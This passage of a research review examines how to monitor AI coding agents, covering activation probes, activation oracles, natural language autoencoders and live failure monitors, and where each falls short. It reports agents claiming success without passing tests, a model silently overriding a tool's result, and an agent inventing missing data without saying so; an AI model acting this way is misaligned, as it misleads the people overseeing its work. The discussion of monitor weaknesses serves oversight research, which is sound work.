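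With 2,048 weights, a probe can also find patterns that exist only by chance. To check for this, Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes, so a moment with passing code might now be labeled "fails". With nothing real to learn, these probes scored 0.50 or 0.51. A higher score would have pointed to a fault in the experiment. But this control can't show what the real probe has learned. If passing code tends to occur late in a run, the probe might only be detecting that the run is nearly over, and shuffling the labels would bring its score down to 0.5 too.

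Another check is to measure how well a classifier performs using only superficial features of the text. For question answering, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59 for a classifier given only word frequencies and text lengths, so the paper's probes must be using something else. Silva and colleagues report only the shuffled-label control.

### What the probes could read

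Silva and colleagues ran two mid-sized open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a harness called mini-swe-agent. The agents attempted 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which produced 22,714 runs and 79,480 edits. The researchers trained separate probes for four properties of the code. These are the AUROCs at the best layer:

| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
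|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| It breaks a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

AUROC compares individual moments here, not whole runs.

The middle layers were usually the most informative. For Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for predicting whether the code passes the tests was 0.65 at the first layer, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at the last. Silva and colleagues suggest that the final layers lose abstract information and instead carry what the model needs to choose its next token.

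Whether code parses is an exception. On SWE-bench Verified the probes did little better than guessing, probably because over 92% of the labels were positive, which left few failures to learn from. On SWE-bench Pro they did much better, but Laguna's probe already reached 0.76 at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing. SWE-bench Pro contains projects in several programming languages, so the probe may mostly have detected languages in which the code often failed to compile.

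The 0.83 for passing the tests may also overstate how well the probes read the state of the code. The data include moments before the agent's first edit, when the code can't yet pass because the task is to fix it. Suppose half of all moments come before the first edit, and the code passes in half of the rest. A probe that could tell only whether the agent had edited anything would then have an AUROC of $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.5)$, which is also 0.83. These proportions are invented, and the real probes may detect much more than whether an edit has happened. Scoring them only on moments after the first edit would show whether they do.

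When the researchers moved a probe from one benchmark to the other without retraining it, its AUROC for predicting whether the code passes the tests fell by 0.04 to 0.09, to between 0.65 and 0.78. The probes that predict whether the code parses fell to near chance. Both benchmarks ask agents to resolve issues in public projects, so a probe's AUROC might drop more on a company's private code.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the code up to 50 steps ahead. They used only longer runs for this, so the scores differ slightly from those in the table. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing the tests changed as follows:

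| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The researchers call this reach of about 25 steps the agent's latent programming horizon and take it as evidence that the model represents code it hasn't written yet. There are other possible explanations. The median run has 52 steps but only two edits, so the code is often the same ten steps later, and a probe that detects only the current state of the code would get those cases right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that probes can also pick up how hard a problem is, and difficulty predicts the outcome any number of steps ahead. That could explain why the scores level off above chance (0.5).

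### Information that the agent doesn't use

Even if a probe does read correctness, the agent may not be using that information, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. To show that it does, they would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's next edit changed. They leave this to future work.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions of this kind in a much simpler setting. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which it saw in full at every step. Before the model began to reason, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations not in the probes' training data. The model still made poor moves. In three cases the researchers examined, it walked into a wall even though it correctly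 answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

When the researchers then replaced the model's reasoning text with text from another decision, its move usually followed the new text. Editing its activations during the reasoning had much less effect. So, at least in this setting, a probe could read information that had little influence on what the agent did.

Okcu and colleagues also measured how far each move fell short of the best one, given the beliefs the probes decoded from the model. This gap shrank from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. Both numbers are rough because they depend on an estimate of the value the model assigns to each position. With four moves to choose from, that estimate correctly predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it.

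A probe can be useful to a supervisor even if the agent ignores the information it detects. If the activations show that the code is broken when the agent is about to announce success, the supervisor wants to know, whatever the reason for the mismatch. But the probe's result isn't enough to conclude that the agent knows its code is broken and is lying.

### Correct code and correct beliefs

A probe for correct code can't detect lost understanding by itself. Consider four agents partway through a task:

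| Agent | Does its code pass? | Does the agent take it to pass? | Has the agent lost understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is halfway through a repair | No | No | No |
| B ran a test command that found no tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| C is about to overwrite a correct fix | Yes | No | Yes |
| D has finished | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect probe for correct code would raise an alarm about A, which is working normally, and about B. It would miss C, which resembles the agents that Kim and colleagues saw destroying their own solutions. A perfect probe for the agent's belief wouldn't be enough either, because B and D would look the same. Only a comparison of the two finds B and C. If $b_t$ is the probability that the agent gives to its code passing at step $t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the code really passes and 0 if it doesn't, the quantity to watch is the mismatch

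$$m_t = |b_t - c_t|$$

If A estimates a 5% chance that its code passes and B estimates a 95% chance, the mismatch is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B, even if their code is identical.

The supervisor can often find $c_t$ by running the project's tests, which is more reliable than using a probe. A probe for correctness is mainly useful when the tests are slow or don't cover what the user wanted. To check other beliefs, such as the shop agent's outdated threshold for free shipping, the supervisor has to get the fact from the outside world.

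The agent's belief is harder to measure because no test suite can supply the labels. Researchers can ask the agent, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does with agents in simulated environments. At a given step, the researchers add a yes-or-no question about the environment to the agent's history, estimate the belief from the response, and correct for bias from the question. The score is positive if the belief agrees with the true state and negative if it doesn't. A supervisor needs this comparison, but the method uses questions rather than activations. In principle, one could train a probe on the answers and then read beliefs from activations without asking.

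A probe trained on facts may end up detecting the agent's beliefs. If an agent is right about its code at 90% of recorded moments, a probe that detects only the agent's belief would agree with the test results 90% of the time, and training would push it only weakly toward detecting anything else. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a case of this in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained a probe on the truth of the model's first answers, froze it, and tracked its output as the user replied. The output changed with whichever answer the model kept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is.

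To find out for coding agents, researchers could test a correctness probe only at moments when the agent was wrong about its code. Such moments are common, as the agents that built on their own unnoticed errors show. If the probe could still detect failing code at those moments, it would work very well as an alarm for agents like B. If it did no better than chance, it would only be measuring the agent's opinion. Silva and colleagues' scores are averages over all moments, so they are consistent with either result.

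### Probes and stated confidence on the same questions

Experiments with question answering give some reason for optimism. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes with methods that use a model's output, such as the probability it assigns to "True". On questions about common misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while the output-based methods had 0.44 to 0.64. On ordinary questions there was almost no difference. The paper attributes this to models repeating misconceptions confidently, so that methods based on their output measure what a model believes rather than whether the belief is correct.

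So the activations helped most where the model held a false belief, which is the case that matters here. But the probes were trained on answers to such questions labelled right or wrong, and a probe trained without labels scored only 0.54 to 0.85. A developer who wants to catch an agent working in the wrong directory might similarly need training examples of that kind of mistake.

The most direct comparison with stated confidence comes from Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered factual, mathematical and logical questions. They stated their confidence before and after answering, and Kale trained probes on their activations at the same two points. On the same test questions, the probes did better in every comparison:

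| Type of question | Gain in AUROC, before answering | Gain in AUROC, after answering | Cut in calibration error, before | Cut in calibration error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Logical | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The improvement in calibration probably overstates what the activations contribute. The probes were trained on 60% of the questions, with the right answers, while the models stated their confidence without that training. Rescaling the stated confidence on the same training questions might have removed much of its calibration error. Rescaling wouldn't have changed the AUROC, so the AUROC gains of 0.05 to 0.15 are better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the stated confidence.

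Probes may help more with smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites an experiment in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time. Their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while probes scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the direction that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction that predicts stated confidence, so either can change while the other stays the same.

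Probing may help less with stronger models. Kale could only ask GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence, because their activations are not public. The confidence they stated after answering mathematical questions had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the open models. Adding the probes' gain of 0.07 brings the open models to about 0.69. The models got different questions wrong, so this isn't a strict comparison, but a supervisor might learn more by asking a strong model than by probing a weak one.

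For coding agents, the closest comparison uses token probabilities in place of stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tests three small coding models on tasks of up to ten turns in Bash, SQL and Python. Its probe averages the activations at the end of each action and predicts whether the run succeeded. The probe's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and it beat rescaled token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and language, by 0.21 on average. However, a classifier that used changes in token probabilities over the run, and no activations, came within 0.06 of the probe on average and beat it once. Some of what a probe adds to a single confidence score may therefore be available from a closer analysis of the agent's output.

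### Translating activations into text

A probe estimates one property, which researchers have to choose in advance. If it gives a 20% chance that the code is correct, the supervisor doesn't learn what is wrong. Several newer methods are designed to describe the contents of activations in words.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to train one on about a million examples, which took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracle is normally a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" According to Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the activation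 enters at the placeholders:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_k = \mathbf{r}_k + s\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_k \rVert \, \frac{\mathbf{h}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_k \rVert}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_k$ is an activation from the model under study, $\mathbf{r}_k$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $k$, and $s$ sets the strength. The oracle receives the direction of the studied model's activation, scaled to a size typical of its own activations.

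Oracles make many mistakes. Torrielli and colleagues tested four of them on models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracles' answers were correct in 17% to 65% of samples. Their stated confidence was useless, and one oracle's was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Repeating the question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared gave a much better estimate of whether that answer was right. Accuracy rose when the answer had to come from a list of 20 words, and in one case it more than doubled.

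In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tested such filtering on the secret-word task. Without it, their oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least eight out of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items remained. Even their improved oracles' answers often contain made-up details. The oracles they trained for specific tasks never outperformed a simple linear probe. Fine-tuning can also leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

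Natural language autoencoders need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a short description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

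where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. An agent could rely on a wrong belief and ignore a correct test result in the same way, and a supervisor would find no sign of it in the final message.

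The descriptions also contain false claims at a rate the researchers call substantial, and further training didn't lower it. For a text about Korean history, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The errors in details are a problem for a supervisor, who may need to know a directory's name or a setting's value.

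A deeper objection is that a description could help rebuild an activation by acting as a label for it, without explaining what it contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar method in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining it.

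Newer versions try to reduce the false claims. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it. This method beat the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of the text and by up to 9.3 points at recovering its details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reward true claims and penalize false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they do it only briefly at the end.

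Bazzani and Mossing also built a test that resembles a supervisor's problem. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented the missing information without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions from honest runs raised a false alarm. The share of inventions that the method caught varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use this test to compare versions. The method also wouldn't help with an agent that believed its false report, since there would be no awareness of an invention to describe.

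It is also unclear how much these methods reveal beyond what the transcript shows. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would change another model's behavior. Claude did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third method based on internal features than with the transcript alone. The tools sometimes supplied useful facts but misled Claude about as often. The experiment tested predictions about what causes a behavior, which is harder to read from activations than what the model currently takes to be true, so the result doesn't rule out using these methods to detect false beliefs.

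### Who can use these methods

A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can record activations as the agent works, or save the transcript and run it through the same model later, as Mammen and colleagues did. Code for natural language autoencoders is public, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* announces an online demonstration for several open models.

For closed models, only the developer and anyone it gives access to can read the activations. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to examine its models before release. A developer could also run a probe inside its service and send the harness only the score, which would reveal little about the model. Users without such a score can have a small open model read the agent's output, as Grotov and Malykh did, but that model's activations reflect its own processing of the text, not the agent's.

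The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A linear probe needs about 2,000 multiplications per reading, which is negligible next to running the model, so it can be used throughout a session. A natural language autoencoder writes around 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The median run in Silva and colleagues' data has 36,000 tokens. One solution is to run a probe on the whole session and use the autoencoder only around the moments the probe flags. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text so that one description covers many tokens. This made invented passages easier to detect until the stretch became longer than the passage, but it obscured anything that appeared at only a single token.

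## Predicting failure during a run

A live monitor is a program that follows an agent's run and raises an alarm when the run seems likely to fail. Most monitors read only text, so they also work with closed models. The text includes the task description, the agent's messages and commands, and the results it received. At fixed points, the monitor computes a risk score from the run so far. If the score is high, the harness can stop the run, restart it, hand the task to another model, or ask a person to look.

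Some monitors, like the one Zhao and colleagues tested, ask a language model to judge the run so far. Others learn from past runs labeled by whether the final code passed the benchmark's tests. These monitors predict test failures with any cause, including lack of skill, not just loss of understanding.

A researcher can easily give a monitor information it wouldn't have during a live run. Many evaluations score monitors after, say, 25% of the steps, but nobody knows when a quarter of a run has passed until the run is over. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, rebuilt a published monitor called Automata to measure the effect. Its AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed step by which it had seen about as much of the run. Predicting failure from only the run's final length gave an AUROC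 of 0.61.

### Repeated actions and undone edits

Some warning signs are simple enough to detect with fixed rules. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied such rules to 2,500 runs, in which five combinations of model and harness each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Sign | Rule | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | Ten or more searches or file reads in a row, with no edit or test | 56.1% | 41.1% |
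| Repeated reading | Three reads of one file within ten actions, with no edit to it in between | 44.7% | 34.0% |
| Repeated search | The same search twice within ten actions | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Undone edits | At least twice, the agent reads a file, makes an edit that fails or gets overwritten, and reads the file again | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Unsupported claim | The last message says the work is done, but no test has passed since the last edit | 9.5% | 7.6% |

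All five signs are more common in failed runs, but none would make a good alarm. About 27% of the runs failed. The figures imply that 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one, so two out of three alarms triggered by search loops would be false. Undone edits are a little more informative, but they are so rare that an alarm based on them would miss over 90% of the failures.

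Task difficulty explains part of these small differences. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks, 49.5% on medium ones and 67.6% on hard ones, and agents fail more of the hard tasks. If the chance of a loop depended only on the task's difficulty group, 49.8% of failed runs and 43.5% of successful ones would still contain one. Difficulty measured this way therefore accounts for about 6 of the 15 percentage points separating failed runs from successful ones, and a finer measure might explain more. An agent working in a large, unfamiliar codebase may also have good reason to read ten files before it edits anything. Shu and colleagues therefore treat the signs as clues to difficulty and as places to start an inspection, not as predictors of failure.

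They found a more specific sign by comparing each failed run with a successful run of the same task. The failed run typically first turned to different functions about 20 steps before it ended, which would leave time to intervene. But a live monitor can make this comparison only if another agent has already solved the task.

### Agents that state a problem and carry on

An agent sometimes writes down what is wrong and then acts as if it hadn't. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) counts a case of this only if the agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and its next action doesn't resolve it. Gathering more evidence, arguing for one side and changing the plan all count as resolving it.

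In one run, the agent had to work out from data which variables in a network influence which others. The task stated that nothing influences the variable U. The agent's analysis produced two links pointing into U, and it wrote that this "contradicts the constraint that U has no parents". It then wrote code that reversed every such link. The result formally satisfied the constraint, but the agent never asked why its analysis had produced those links, and the run failed. In another run, an agent trying to recover database records noted at four steps that the log file it needed was missing. It suggested a sensible alternative, working with the five records it had, but then ran another check on the same database.

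The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the definition and asked it to find such cases in 44 complete runs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2. It flagged 16 runs, of which 15 failed (94%). Of the 28 runs it didn't flag, 13 failed (46%), so it flagged only 15 of the 28 runs that failed.

A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers counted words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agent's reasoning and split the runs at the median count. Of the runs with more of these words, 90% failed, compared with 39% of the rest. When each method could flag only 16 runs, Claude flagged 15 that failed and the word count flagged 14. Both methods flagged ten of the same runs, all of which failed.

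The result was weaker on a second model, Gemma4-31B. Across its 43 runs, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of unflagged runs failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no reasoning text for Claude to read. Even with Qwen, flagged runs failed less often than unflagged ones among the third of runs with the least reasoning.

The warning also comes late. In Qwen's failed runs, the first flagged passage appeared a median of 84% of the way through, about nine steps before the end. Claude had the complete run when it flagged these passages, so a monitor that had only the run so far might flag them even later. No human checked whether the flagged passages fit the definition, and the comparison doesn't separate hard tasks from easy ones.

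Still, unlike a risk score, this kind of flag gives the supervisor a quotation of the problem and of the action the agent took despite it. It applies only to problems that the agent has noticed. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory wrote nothing about a conflict because it saw none until step 23.

### Finding the first mistake

A monitor that could find the step where a run went wrong would help even with problems the agent hasn't noticed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests whether language models can do this. Two annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, which covered software engineering, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. They agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa of 0.77) and on where it was (0.73), and a third annotator settled disagreements.

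Mistakes came in streaks. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In about 84% of failed runs in software engineering and on the command line, the last step looked correct on its own, so a supervisor who read only the end would have seen no problem. Noticing a mistake didn't seem to help the agent recover. In software engineering, agents solved the task in 76% of the runs with a mistake, whether or not they noticed it. On the command line, they solved 18% when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they didn't. The researchers think the environment explains the difference between the two settings, since failing tests push a programming agent towards a fix.

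They then asked six language models to find the first mistake in a selection of 1,423 complete runs. These are results for three of the models on the 600 software engineering runs, 306 of which contained a mistake:

| Judge | Found the exact step | Came within three steps | Share of faulty runs flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 71% | 60% |
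| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 82% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 32% | 66% |
| Flagging every run | – | – | 100% | 51% |

The paper describes detecting a faulty run as much easier than locating its first mistake. Detection scores were higher, but the best judge's F1 score was only slightly better than flagging every run would achieve. GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 score for detection, 0.70, compared with 0.68 for flagging every run. On the command-line tasks, the best judge scored 0.88, compared with 0.86 for flagging everything. Newer models may do better, but live monitoring is harder than this test because these judges could see how each run ended.

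Training on the annotations seems to help. The researchers trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, to label each step as correct or incorrect, and they report that it locates first mistakes better than the large models. They also used it to choose among several finished attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. To choose well, Scout had to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task, which most tests of live monitors don't require.

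### How a score can do well without seeing the run

A high AUROC across many tasks may show only that a monitor recognizes hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the web framework Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, and it solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a monitor ignores the runs and scores each run with its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

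There are ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs. With ties counting as half, the pairs break down as follows:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and success both on the first task | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Failure and success both on the second task | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Failure on the second task, success on the first | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the first task, success on the second | 1 | 0 |
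| **All pairs** | **100** | **90** |

The overall AUROC is high, at 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.50 because all ten runs have the same score.

To separate the two abilities, the researchers define a unit as one model working on one task. Suppose unit $u$ has $P_u$ failed runs and $N_u$ successful runs, and $A_u$ is the AUROC among those runs. The within-task AUROC averages over units, weighting each by its number of pairs:

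$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u A_u}{\sum_u P_u N_u}$$

A unit where every run succeeded or every run failed has no pairs, so it doesn't count. If there are $P$ failed runs and $N$ successful runs in total, the share of all pairs that come from the same unit is

$$w = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_u P_u N_u$$

The AUROC over all runs, called pooled AUROC, is then a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}} + w\,A_{\text{within}}$$

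Here $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC for pairs from different units. In the Django example, $w$ is 18/100 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives $0.82 \times 0.988 + 0.18 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90$, as before.

$w$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and was only 0.00068 in a collection of 5,000 runs covering 500 tasks. If a monitor for those runs went from guessing within each task to ranking every pair within a task perfectly, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003. The usual score therefore barely reflects the ability a supervisor needs when deciding whether to interrupt a particular run.

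### Comparing runs of the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on public collections of agents' repeated attempts at the same tasks. The largest held 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, and another held 67,074 runs by the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. They tested their own predictors, which used features such as repeated actions, error messages and message length, and existing monitors, including EarlyEval, a published system for ending runs early.

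| Predictor | Runs by | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task, without seeing the run | Llama 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Behavior in the first 2 turns | Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behavior in the first 5 turns | Llama 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behavior in the first 10 turns | Llama 3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Behavior in the first 20 turns | Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behavior in the first 2 to 20 turns | Qwen3-Coder | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
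| Automata, after one turn | Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval, before the run starts | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | Qwen3-Coder | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

Whatever EarlyEval detects before the run must be a property of the task, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

For the Llama models, the signal grew stronger as the run went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the increase wasn't just due to easy runs finishing and dropping out.

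Failures of stronger models were harder to predict. Across 17 models in a third collection, the within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.66. It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The collection has only 1,000 usable pairs, or about 60 per model, so the individual figures are rough, and the models differ in more than strength. But if the trend is real, monitors that work well on older or smaller agents may be of little use with the best current ones. Strong agents' failures may be harder to detect because their failed runs look like competent work on a slightly wrong idea, without the errors and repeated commands seen when weak agents fail.

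The researchers also trained activation probes to predict the final outcome after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, these averaged 0.51 for both models tested. For one model, Laguna-XS.2, the experiment had enough data to rule out a true value above about 0.55, but not a weak signal of around 0.53. Probes could identify from the activations how long the run had lasted and, almost perfectly, which project the agent was working on. Knowing the project and the run's length helps to predict failure across tasks but not within one.

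A monitor can also do well by recognizing which model is running. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models that each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once. After 20 steps, monitors trained on the agents' behavior had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the task reached 0.92. When two models attempted the same task and only one failed, the monitors picked the failed run 60% to 61% of the time. Always picking the weaker model's run, which requires knowing only the models' names, was right 72% of the time. When the stronger model had failed and the weaker one had succeeded, the monitors were right only 42% of the time. They had apparently learned to detect the weaker model's style, so a proper test has to keep both the task and the model fixed.

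Attempts at the same task can end differently, so there is something for a monitor to predict, even though current monitors mostly fail to predict it. In an older set of repeated runs by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty and 42% to differences between attempts by the same model.

### Stopping and restarting runs

If a monitor can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones, stopping the runs it flags should save little. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs. In each trial, a program tried to solve as many of 250 tasks as possible with a fixed budget of tokens. It chose a task, drew one of the recorded runs at random, subtracted the tokens that run had used from the budget, and received the run's result. Choosing tasks by their estimated difficulty worked well. When the program also stopped runs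 that Automata flagged after five turns, it solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, so stopping them had no detectable benefit. When it stopped flagged runs but didn't choose tasks by difficulty, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than when it only chose tasks by difficulty.

With simulated monitors, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 when the budget was 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 when it was 5 million. Real monitors at that stage scored 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds come from one model and one set of tasks. With the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and stopping runs became worthwhile only at 25 million.

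*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined restarts in more detail, using 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and harness. The main decision point was 20,000 tokens into the run. In the Qwen3-Coder runs, 88% of the agents still working at that point had already run a test and 33% had edited code, so there was some work to judge. Even so, the within-task AUROC was about 0.50 for every method tested. One method was trained only on pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task. Another, a small language model fine-tuned to read the latest messages, scored 0.50 on 32,406 runs (95% interval 0.48 to 0.51).

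The signal appeared later but was weak. With Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC rose to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. Even at the end of a run, the share of the reference patch's changes that the agent's edits overlapped gave an AUROC of only 0.62, so an agent can evidently edit the right places and still get the fix wrong.

The researchers then simulated restarts with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. At 20,000 tokens, one policy restarted the half of runs that a monitor rated riskiest, and another restarted a random half. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

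| Harness and model | No restarts | Restart the riskiest half | Restart a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing solved more tasks than restarting in 216 of 224 combinations of budget, policy and threshold, and tied in seven. In the remaining combination, restarting solved less than 0.01 percentage points more tasks. Restarting also used more tokens on average. A restart throws away the first 20,000 tokens of exploration and leaves 55,000 for the new attempt. If that attempt needs 60,000 tokens, it fails, although an uninterrupted run of the same length would have succeeded.

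With SWE-agent, using the monitor's scores was still about 2 percentage points better than restarting at random. Srinivasan and colleagues show that the monitor mostly spotted hard tasks rather than failing runs. Of the difference, 1.75 points came from which tasks the policy interrupted and about 0.24 from which attempts it interrupted within a task. The monitor mainly avoided interrupting runs that were about to succeed on easy tasks.

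These three studies come from overlapping teams at the same university, and two of them use the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs, so they are not three independent confirmations. Their monitors were also fairly simple, and none used a leading language model to judge the first part of a run, so a better monitor may exist.

### Why activation probes seemed to do better

Silva and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.83 for probes that read whether an agent's code currently passes its tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified runs from the same collection, by the same two models, and their probes averaged 0.51. Both results can be right, because the probes had different jobs:

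| What the probe predicts | Compared across tasks | Compared within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the current code passes, at any point in the run | 0.73 (Laguna), 0.83 (Qwen3.6) | Not tested |
| Whether the run will succeed, in the first ten turns | About 0.1 higher than within a task (Laguna) | 0.51 for both models |

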